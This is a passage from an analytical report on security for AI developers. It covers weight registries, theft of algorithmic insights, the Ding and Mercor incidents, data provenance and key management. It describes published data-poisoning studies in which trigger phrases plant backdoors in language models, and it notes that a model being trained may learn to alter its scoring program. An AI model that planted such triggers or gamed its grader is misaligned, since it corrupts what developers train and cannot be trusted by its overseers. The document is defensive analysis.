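The *Code of Practice for GPAI* calls for "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored" to account for copies of unreleased parameters. It also calls for alerts when someone copies parameters to a device that the company does not manage. The duty to protect a model's parameters lasts until the developer publishes them for download or securely deletes them, so a model that customers can use only through an API remains covered. Models less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download are exempt.

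Because the registry covers stored parameters, it might not include rollout engines that hold weights only in memory. The code has separate measures for weights in temporary storage and in use, but they do not require a list of those copies. The registry entry also does not require developers to record which version each device holds, who is responsible for it or when to delete it, although they would need those details to find forgotten checkpoints and retire them. Companies may also replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same objective.

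The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. As of early September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the registry measure. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). The number of signatories does not show how many companies keep a registry, because the safety and security chapter applies only to the few that provide the most advanced models.

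## Research findings and source code

A developer can list every stored copy of a model's weights in a registry because each copy is a file on some device. The knowledge of how to build a model is harder to list because it is spread across code, documents and people. RAND addressed this problem in July 2026, two years after its study of weights.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count a technique or piece of know-how as an algorithmic insight if it is new and makes AI systems significantly better, for example by making them cheaper to run, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and the code that implements it, but not weights, raw datasets or computing power. It also excludes public machine-learning knowledge, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

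They sort insights into three categories:

- Pretraining and training-time insights include model architectures, training algorithms, ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how performance changes with computing power, data and model size.
- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on preference data.
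- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. They include compression methods and harnesses, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through longer tasks.

These techniques matter because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, finding that the computing power required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that average rate, a technique that halves the computing power needed for training would be worth roughly eight months of ordinary progress to a competitor without it.

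Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains later. Someone who had obtained RLHF before its publication, for instance, could have made each language model they trained afterwards much easier to use. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable, in some respects, than any single model. RAND's 2024 decision to put weights first still makes sense, since it rested partly on weights being easier to protect.

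The Chinese developer DeepSeek has been cited as an example of good techniques making up for limited hardware. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The saving is real but much harder to measure than the $5.6 million figure suggests.

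### A short trick and a large codebase

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use six properties to describe an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily it can leak, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it.

The illustrative entries below compare the properties of two examples. One is a newly discovered rule for shrinking the adjustments to a model's weights toward the end of training. The other is the full codebase a developer uses to run training across thousands of chips.

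| Property | Short training trick | Large training codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Size: how much information it contains | A few sentences or lines of code | Tens of thousands of lines |
| Access: who needs it for their work | A small team at first, then everyone who runs training | Many engineers, who read and change it daily |
| Medium: where it exists | Code, notes, messages and memory | Repositories, laptops and backups, with the general design also in engineers' memories |
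| Observability: what outsiders can infer | Probably nothing, if it leaves no trace in the model's behavior | Very little, although low prices might suggest an efficient system |
| Transferability: how widely it works | Possibly high, if it works for models of any size | Lower, because it depends on the company's own chips and tools |
| Shelf life: how long it gives an advantage | Until someone else finds it, which could take weeks or years | Longer as a whole, although individual parts go out of date |

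Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reason that larger and more complex insights are harder to steal. That is true if the thief has to remember the insight or describe it in conversation, but size is little protection against copying. A codebase of 50,000 lines of about 40 characters each is 2 MB, a millionth of the size of the weights in the earlier trillion-parameter example. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of those weights by hours would have no noticeable effect on the theft of the codebase.

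Once the developer starts using the trick, it is also in the codebase. A thief who copies the code may get dozens of such tricks without necessarily knowing which ones matter. A researcher who explains the trick over dinner reveals only one, but can also explain why it works and which alternatives failed.

### How RAND studied the theft of insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts judged how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker and how well defenses would work. The researchers combined these judgments into scores and used the gaps between attack and defense to adjust the five insight security levels. They also reviewed published literature and held eight follow-up interviews.

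The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the 2024 study, and uses that study's nine categories. Five of the six new vectors involve people or what they can see and hear: drawing information out of staff in conversation, learning from former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a deployed model later reveals insights.

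The experts considered several attack vectors feasible even for amateurs, the weakest class of attacker, including exposed credentials, badly configured systems, tricking staff into helping, and former employees. Such attacks work mainly because defenders make mistakes. The experts were most concerned about human intelligence gathering, which ranges from bribery to an employee saying too much at a conference. Workshop participants thought that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

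These are informed opinions about what could happen, not measurements of how often it happens. The group's makeup may also have affected the results, since four participants specialized in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research. The group could therefore better judge how an insight might leak than how much a restriction would slow the people working on it.

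Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn about developers' own AI tools. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might answer a question with material the person asking has no permission to see. The asset map should therefore include the assistant's access as well as employees' access.

### Compartments from ISL2 to ISL5

The main defense RAND proposes is to divide research into compartments, much as governments do with their most sensitive programs. This limits how much a single thief, careless employee or stolen password can expose. ISL1 has no compartments, because at that level the developer is still establishing basic security.

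Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces computing costs. Dr. Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets an answer | What an intruder gains by compromising her account or her team's systems |
|---|---|---|
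| Before ISL1 | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe |
| ISL1 | She opens the training team's repository, as any logged-in employee can | The whole recipe and other teams' work |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's lead, who provides a summary | Her team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | A researcher in the training compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel | Her team's material and the summary, with a risk that unusual requests trigger an alert |
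| ISL4 | Two authorized people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique mark | The same material, but any leaked copy can be traced |
| ISL5 | Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it on removable media | Only material in her own compartment, which has no network connection to the others |

At ISL2, the separation depends on managers and habit. Nothing technical prevents the training team's lead from sending the whole recipe.

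ISL3 formalizes the arrangement by giving each compartment a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own nondisclosure agreement. The company's access system enforces the list, and monitoring software records what passes between compartments.

At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server in one compartment can't decrypt data from another. The operating system also tags sensitive files and any files derived from them. If a researcher copies part of a restricted summary into a report, the report inherits the restrictions.

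ISL5 separates people and buildings as well. Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in one at a time and may have to wait before joining another. The compartments are in isolated facilities and use equipment from different suppliers, so a compromised supplier is less likely to expose them all. A state that wanted all the insights would have to mount a separate operation against each compartment.

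The summaries are a weak point in this scheme. Someone has to decide what Dr. Chen needs, and she can't easily tell whether they left out something important. A trick that takes two sentences to explain may also be impossible to summarize usefully without revealing it. Compartments also don't protect an insight from the people who work inside them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest possible compartment boundaries, such as between current capabilities and future research plans, or between general techniques and those specific to dangerous capabilities. They do not say how many compartments a developer should have.

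### Whether a list of crown jewels is enough

Asset-centric threat modeling usually concentrates protection on a few critical assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues question whether this works for insights. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, and some of the most important insights are short enough to mention in passing. An organization that protects only a few obvious items could therefore leak something just as valuable in an ordinary meeting.

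They also object to matching controls to types of insight, because a rule written for one form of a training recipe would not cover its other forms.

Developers still need an asset list despite these objections. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each developer to decide which insights are sensitive, and they expect the six properties to help. Compartments also require someone to group insights and say who needs each group. But the list needs more detail than a list for weights. An entry for a recipe should name every form it takes, including the people who know it, and the rules for handling it should be based on the most exposed form.

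It makes sense to raise the general level of security across research and reserve the strictest compartments for insights that would give a thief a large and lasting advantage. Giving every insight the highest rating would repeat the over-classification seen in government, and some insights will leak or be rediscovered whatever the developer does. RAND does not estimate the damage from losing particular insights, so the developer has to make that judgment itself.

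### The cost to research

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, which resemble good practice at any technology company, but they disagreed more as the restrictions tightened. ISL3 bans personal devices for AI research and limits copying and screen capture. ISL4 adds travel rules, reports on personal relationships and a ban on AI coding assistants that send data to outside vendors. At ISL5, staff cannot work on insights remotely, and some might have to live at or near the site.

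Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that some of the physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against electronic emissions, were worth the money, but most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that supporters of strong security and people worried about lost productivity mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security reduced productivity. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the lost productivity for a particular organization.

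Whether compartments are worthwhile depends on how much they slow research, how much they reduce the chance of theft, and how large a lead a theft would erase. As a simplified example, suppose they slow a developer's research by 10% for two years, so it loses 2.4 months of progress, and a theft would erase an eight-month lead over a competitor. Judged by the lead alone, the compartments are worthwhile only if they reduce the chance of theft over those two years by at least 30 percentage points (2.4 ÷ 8 = 0.3). If they slow research by only 2%, the threshold falls to 6 points.

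This leaves out any harm to the public if the stolen insight makes dangerous capabilities easier to obtain, which would be a reason to accept a larger slowdown. The size of the slowdown is also a guess, because neither side of the argument had measurements. A developer could learn a lot by testing compartments on one project first.

### The Linwei Ding case

The theft of AI documents from Google is an unusually well-documented example of what one employee can take. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run efficiently in its AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. Prosecutors alleged that he took more than 1,000 files.

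The trade secrets fell into seven categories. Four covered hardware: the internal specifications of Google's own AI chips, the systems built from those chips, Google's custom GPU machines, and a component of a specialized network card. The other three covered the software that manages the AI chips, the GPUs, and the network card. None of the seven covered model weights or training data.

The software designs fit RAND's definition of algorithmic insights fairly well, since its examples include methods for spreading training across many machines. The chip designs don't fit it, because RAND treats computing power as a separate input. A developer that listed only RAND's three categories as its research assets could therefore leave out more than half of the categories in this case.

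Google had many of the controls that a security team would expect. The Department of Justice listed two-factor authentication, checks on each device, logs of employees' file transfers and a system for detecting data leaving the network. Google also limited access to these trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued many of the documents were open to a wide range of employees and contractors. The jury still convicted him, but at a company of Google's size, the group of employees whose work relates to a trade secret can be very large.

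Prosecutors said Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. RAND describes this problem of one insight moving from one form to another. A label on the original document may not carry over when its text is copied into a new file. RAND's clipboard controls at ISL3 and its tracking of derived files at ISL4 address this weakness, although it is impossible to know whether they would have stopped him. Compartments might have protected the detailed chip specifications better than the GPU software, which he needed for his job.

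Google did not discover the uploads until around December 29, 2023, about 19 months after they began. Earlier that month, it had detected a smaller set of uploads to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI startup. It then searched his past network activity and found the original uploads.

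The records that exposed him had therefore existed for months before anyone examined them for this purpose. If someone had searched his full history after the first alert, they might have discovered the theft three weeks sooner. That could have mattered, because the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* states that he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which was after he had signed the statement.

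In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires knowing or intending that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on August 20, but the theft convictions remained. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that there was not enough evidence that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the thefts, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

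Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that this was above the standard range of zero to six months, and that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

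The case is better evidence of how documents leave a company than of what they are worth to a competitor. The indictment quotes a document from Ding's startup about replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. A new company would also have needed a lot of money and engineering skill to turn chip designs into a working supercomputer.

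### The Claude Code leak

In 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant. Press reports put it at about 500,000 lines, far more than the tens of thousands in RAND's example of a complete training pipeline, but its size alone doesn't mean it warranted stronger protection.

Claude Code runs on customers' computers and sends requests to a model that runs elsewhere, so it does not need to contain the model's weights or training code. Customers can watch what it does, and competitors can imitate many of its features without seeing the source code, which limits the benefit of keeping that code secret.

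There is still a case for some confidentiality. RAND counts harnesses among inference and deployment insights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that small teams can use such techniques to get more out of publicly available models. Source code can also reveal unreleased features, and attackers can study it for weaknesses. These reasons support a middle tier, while the top tier would better suit a short piece of unpublished training code that a competitor could not work out from the product.

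Secrecy is only part of the rating. A coding assistant can change files and run commands, so a tampered version could harm many customers at once. It deserves a high rating for integrity even if its source is public. An illustrative set of ratings for different kinds of code might be:

| Code | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished training trick | High | Moderate | Low |
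| Full training codebase | High | High | Moderate |
| Software that assigns work to chips | Moderate | High | High |
| Coding assistant on customers' computers | Moderate | High | Moderate |

The two incidents also call for different controls. Google needed to detect an authorized employee moving documents to a personal account. The most useful control against accidental publication is checking everything in a release before it goes out, since compartments do little if the company itself publishes their contents.

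A developer can reduce the damage from such a mistake by keeping more kinds of sensitive material out of customer software. At ISL2, RAND already bars developers from putting access keys in code that runs on customers' machines. The same rule could cover unpublished research and internal plans, so that a leak of the product's source code would not expose them.

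## Training data, preference data and reinforcement-learning environments

An AI developer writes most of its own code, but much of its training data comes from websites, publishers, customers and paid contractors. Outsiders therefore hold copies of some of the data and can change some of it before the developer receives it. Whether the copies or the possible changes matter more depends on the kind of data.

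### What would hurt most for each kind of data

The main danger to training data from the public web is tampering, because anyone who can publish a web page can write text intended for a model's training set. The original text is not secret, although a cleaned and filtered version may be.

Disclosure matters more for licensed and customer data. A leak of licensed text could break a contract, and a leak of customer data could expose other people's secrets. Backups don't help with either, because they can't make leaked data private again.

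Preference data shows how a developer wants its models to behave, and a competitor could train on it directly. It is also easy to corrupt without adding suspicious text. If an intruder swaps the labels on some pairs of answers, training will push the model toward the worse answer in those pairs.

The parts of a reinforcement-learning environment can fail in different ways. Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the scoring program runs hidden tests. If the task and tests leak into later training data, they lose their value, as leaked evaluation questions do. If someone alters the scoring program so that it accepts code with a particular security flaw, training will reward the model for writing that flaw, even though every task file is intact.

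The ratings below are illustrative. Replacement cost means the cost of obtaining something equally useful after the original is lost or spoiled.

| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw public web text | Low | High | Low to moderate, since some pages change or disappear |
| Cleaned and filtered dataset | Moderate to high | High | Moderate, if the developer keeps the raw data and the cleaning code |
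| Licensed data | Moderate | High | Moderate, since the seller usually has a copy |
| Customer data | High | High if used for training | Often impossible to replace |
| Preference data | High | High | High, because people must judge the answers again |
| Environment tasks and answers | High | High | High, because a leak can spoil them even if the developer still has a copy |
| Environment scoring programs | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high |

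Data that a developer collects from its own staff can be just as sensitive. In April 2026, Meta began recording US employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screen content to teach AI systems to use computers. Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, describes a flaw that left the databases open to all Meta workers. Engineers released a fix within four hours of discovering the flaw on June 18, but on June 22 an engineer warned that the data was still exposed. Meta suspended the program and said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any data. Keystroke recordings can capture passwords and unreleased work, so a dataset like this may need as much protection as the most sensitive information it contains.

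### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

The breach began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services and is downloaded millions of times a day. In late March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in it. The code searched for ways into other systems, which according to TechInformed included cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys staff use to log in to remote machines. The malicious versions disappeared within hours of being discovered.

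Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated June 25, told affected contractors that an intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and March 30 and downloaded data. Mercor has not described each step, but the dates are consistent with stolen credentials, since a stolen password works until someone changes it. Mercor says it now changes all its credentials regularly.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken the data. Nolan reported that it was unclear how the gang got it, although security researchers thought TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$. The gang claimed to have as much as 4 TB, including 939 GB of source code, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

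The intruder had enough time to copy 4 TB, which takes about nine hours at 1 gigabit per second, but that does not confirm the claim. The figure for source code, 939 GB, is far more than programmers at a three-year-old company could have typed, so if the figure is accurate, the archive probably included other kinds of files.

Mercor (2026) published the results of its investigation in June. They confirm much less than the gang claimed:

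| Data | Claimed or alleged | Confirmed by Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Total taken | Up to 4 TB | The intruder downloaded data, but Mercor gave no total |
| Source code | 939 GB | Not addressed |
| Customers' datasets and AI projects | Unconfirmed online reports of exposure | "Very limited" impact on customer information, with no details |
| Contractors' data | Lawsuits allege exposure of interview recordings, facial biometrics and computer screenshots | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
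| Employees' data | Not a prominent claim | None affected |

Mercor did not say how many people were in the subset, but even 1% of its experts would be nearly 50,000 people. Mercor said there was no evidence of fraud using their data.

Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reported in April, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Meta later ended the relationship as part of its security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. But Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless Mercor excludes Meta from the frontier labs.

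### Assets held by suppliers

Mercor attributes the limited effect on customers to many of them using their own platforms for the work. Data kept on those platforms could not leak from Mercor's systems. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure by having contractors write and judge answers on a system it controls. It then has to manage accounts for many outsiders, who can still photograph their screens or remember what they saw.

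A supplier that never receives the finished dataset can still hold other parts of the project. TechInformed notes that Mercor's projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion, which store messages, tables and documents. A conversation about why an answer deserves a low score might reveal what an unreleased model is meant to do. An asset list should therefore include the instructions, messages and drafts that a supplier holds, and the date by which the supplier must delete them.

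The developer also depends on its supplier's suppliers. Thorough questions about Mercor's own staff and offices would not have revealed the problem in LiteLLM. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an early draft of a standard for resisting the most capable states, proposes that developers keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by criticality and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Passing requirements down is harder with free software, because its maintainers may have no contract with anyone in the chain.

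An intruder may alter training data as well as steal it. In its June statements, Mercor discussed data that the intruder downloaded, but not whether the intruder could have changed any. A customer that received data during or after the intrusion would want to check it before training on it.

### The 250-document poisoning study

Data poisoning means altering training data to change how the finished model behaves. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

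The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens (words or fragments of words). These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it encountered the phrase and behave normally otherwise. To separate the effects of model size and data quantity, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of data. They repeated each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

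One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a shrinking share of the data as the models grew:

| Model size | Approximate training data | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
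| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The result is good evidence that poisoned documents can pose a serious risk even when they make up a small share of the training data. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior that does limited damage, and the researchers did not establish that 250 documents would be enough to make a model write subtly insecure code. They also put the documents into the training set themselves, so they did not measure how hard this would be for a real attacker, who would have to get past the developer's selection and filtering.

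Another uncertainty is whether poisoned pretraining data still affects a model after post-training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The effects of three of its four attacks measurably persisted when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, and those of the attack that produced gibberish persisted at 0.001%. Developers therefore can't safely rely on post-training to remove the effects of poisoning, although even 0.001% is about six times the share of training data that 250 documents made up for the largest model in the 2025 study.

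The 2025 study also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data when models were fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. A few hundred documents are a tiny part of a web crawl, but when a developer buys data, a single contractor might produce that many examples in ordinary work. The developer should therefore limit how much unreviewed data any one person can contribute.

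### Records, hashes and write permission

If a supplier reports a breach, the developer needs to know which of its datasets came from that supplier and which models it trained on them. A provenance record answers this by listing where data came from and what happened to it afterwards. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends tracking provenance throughout the life of an AI system. For a purchased environment, the record might look like this invented example:

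| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Supplier A, under a contract that gives the developer exclusive use |
| Received | April 2, 2026 |
| Contents | 400 coding tasks, hidden tests and a scoring program |
| Original fingerprint | Hash of each file, signed by the supplier |
| Changes | 12 faulty tasks removed on April 9, with the names of the editor and reviewer |
| Used in | Two training runs, with the saved version of the data for each |

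With this record, the developer could quickly find both training runs if it learned that someone had tampered with Supplier A's files in March. Provenance also helps with disputes over ownership. The lawsuits against Mercor allege that it trained customers' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor disputes this. A developer that knew the origin of each batch could find the disputed material without suspecting everything it had bought.

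The fingerprint in the record is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different hash, so a developer can detect changes by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the recorded one. The recorded hash must be stored where an intruder who changes the file can't also change the hash. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, because only someone with the right private key can produce it. The joint guidance recommends hashes to check data in storage and transit, and signatures to authenticate later revisions.

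A valid hash and signature do not show that the original file was harmless. Both will be valid if the supplier signs a poisoned example submitted by a contractor, or if an intruder steals the supplier's signing key and uses it to sign a poisoned file.

Hashes work well for files that should stay the same, but web pages often change for innocent reasons. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and replace what later users receive. It estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets in 2022. If the list included hashes, users could reject the replacements, but they would also reject images that a website had merely resized. A developer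 can avoid this problem in later training runs by reusing its own downloaded copy, although that copy could already be poisoned.

A developer also needs to limit who can change data after it arrives. In one arrangement, the collection system can add new files to the raw store but not edit old ones. The cleaning program reads those files and writes its results to a second store, which the training job can read from but not write to. An intruder who takes over the training job then can't rewrite the data for the next run.

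Scoring programs need an even stricter separation. The people who write tasks could propose changes to the scoring program, but someone else should approve them. The model in training should have no way to edit the program. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so the model may learn to change the scoring program if that is easier than solving the task.

### Screening data from outside

Provenance records and hashes can't identify hostile content that was in the data from the start, so the developer also has to inspect incoming data. Thiergart and colleagues treat inputs as critical assets alongside models and research, because an attacker could use them to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger activates. Their draft requires all external data to go first to a staging area physically separate from the developer's internal systems.

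Automated screening then looks for poisoning, attempts to bypass a model's safety restrictions and inputs designed to make it fail. Only data that passes can leave quarantine and move inside. The rule covers training text, evaluation data, prompts, code, images, audio and video, regardless of how the developer plans to use them. Training data and infrastructure code must meet stricter thresholds because a successful attack on them could do more damage.

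People review all the quarantined data or a sample large enough to check how well the detector works, and they handle ambiguous cases and errors. The detailed controls don't require anyone to review data the detector has approved, although the draft's overview could suggest that a person checks everything. A poisoned document that fools the detector could therefore enter the training data without anyone having read it.

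Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, calling reliable detection an open research problem and the best available measures "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They ask for suggestions and want developers to fund research, but are not certain that the necessary breakthroughs will come.

Screening is difficult at this scale. If a developer collects one billion documents and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will quarantine about one million harmless documents. Reviewing them at one minute each would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. If the detector catches 90% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can plant 2,500. Screening still helps, because planting more documents takes more effort and makes the attack easier to notice, especially if many of them are similar, although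 the attacker can vary them to avoid this.

The staging area also depends on the software that runs it. According to the draft, attacks on software and training data could reinforce each other, and hostile content could target AI systems used to review code. An intruder who first weakens the detector may not need to disguise the poisoned data well, so the detector also needs a high integrity rating.

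### Whether data still ranks below weights

RAND gave two main reasons in 2024 for prioritizing weights over training data: developers have less exclusive control over their data, and a thief who takes it still has to train a model.

The first reason is convincing for web text but not always for purchased environments. If the supplier sells the same environment to several developers, none has exclusive control and theft harms each one less. If a developer pays for exclusive use, the environment may be as private as the developer's weights, except that the supplier probably still has a copy. RAND's later study of algorithmic insights doesn't settle the question, because it excludes raw datasets, but an environment also contains software and ideas about how to teach a skill.

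The second reason still applies to environments. If an environment contained 2,000 tasks and each took an expert 20 hours at $100 an hour, the experts' time would cost $4 million, about 5% of the $78 million training cost that RAND cited for GPT-4. A thief would need a good base model and plenty of computing power to make much use of the environment, but a competitor with both would save the money and, perhaps more importantly, the months needed to build it.

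Like code, environments are small enough to copy quickly. If the 2,000 tasks take up 10 GB, copying them at 1 gigabit per second would take 80 seconds, so the developer would have to rely mainly on restricting who can open the files.

For confidentiality, it makes sense to rank most data below unreleased weights and to place exclusive reinforcement-learning environments near the full training codebase. Integrity needs a different ranking because anyone who can change the training data or a scoring program may be able to change the weights without access to them. Data and scoring programs therefore need the same integrity rating as the model they help produce.

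## Signing keys, identity systems and administrator credentials

Keys and login systems determine who can open other assets, so they give more direct control over those assets than training data or scoring programs do. A key that decrypts model weights is typically 256 bits long and contains no information about the model. It would be worthless without the weights.

Such a key can still deserve more protection than any single file it opens. One key often unlocks many assets, including some the developer hasn't created yet, so a thief who keeps it can wait for a better model. It is also short enough to write on a scrap of paper, so limits on outgoing data don't protect it. A developer can replace a stolen key, unlike stolen weights, but only after noticing the theft. Even then, the new key doesn't protect data the thief has already copied and decrypted.

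Under NIST's rule, a key takes the rating of what it unlocks, so a key to one secret checkpoint gets the same rating as a key to 40. A developer that wants to rank its keys has to record separately how much each one can open.

### The dependency rule

An asset can be no safer than the systems that control it. Suppose a developer encrypts its weights and keeps the decryption key in a key service, a system that stores keys and decides which people and programs may use them. The protection of the weights then depends on a chain:

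| Link | What an intruder who controls it could do |
|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Copy them, but not read them |
| Decryption key | Read any copy of the weights, on any computer |
| Key service | Have the service decrypt the weights |
| Key service's administrators | Add an account to the list of those allowed to decrypt |
| Login system | Sign in as an administrator, or create a new one |

An intruder who takes over the login system doesn't have to break the encryption on the weights. They still need a copy of the weights, but the login system probably controls access to the storage too.

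Money spent blocking one route of attack does little if another remains much easier. Suppose, using invented figures, that an intruder has a 2% chance per year of compromising the key directly, 2% for the key service, 2% for an administrator and 10% for the login system, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (0.98³ × 0.9), or about 15%. Making direct theft of the key impossible would reduce this only to about 14%, while bringing the login system down to 2% would reduce it to about 8%. The calculation is simplified, since real failures are often connected.

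The dependency maps in Crown Jewels Analysis can show such a chain if the analyst records both what each system needs to run and who can change it.

### Microsoft's tier zero

Microsoft built the dependency rule into its advice for companies that use Active Directory, its system for managing accounts and logins. The original model has three tiers. Tier 0 contains the systems that control identities across the whole network and the accounts that administer them. Tier 1 contains servers and business applications, and tier 2 contains employees' computers. Microsoft later replaced this with a model that also covers cloud services. In the new model, tier 0 became part of the "control plane", the systems that control who can access everything else. Many security teams still use the term "tier 0".

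A system in a lower tier must not be able to control one in a higher tier. Administrators must not use their tier-zero credentials on a lower-tier machine, because an intruder there could capture them. Both rules follow from what Microsoft calls the clean source principle, under which whatever a system relies on for its security must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself.

For an AI developer, tier zero would include the login system and the key service, but also some less obvious systems:

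- the deployment tool that can install new code on the key service
- the software that lets IT staff run commands on administrators' laptops
- the backup system, because a copy of the login system may contain password data
- the help desk's account tools, if they can reset an administrator's password.

Model weights are valuable, but they do not belong in tier zero because they don't control access to anything else. Microsoft's tiers measure control, so a developer needs a separate rating for the harm that theft would cause.

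Tier zero tends to grow, since any tool that can change a tier-zero system must also be treated as tier zero. A developer can often keep it small by removing the tool's access. For example, it could take the key service off the company-wide update system and have a few administrators install updates by hand. This gives attackers fewer ways in, but security fixes may arrive later.

### The signing key that Storm-0558 stole

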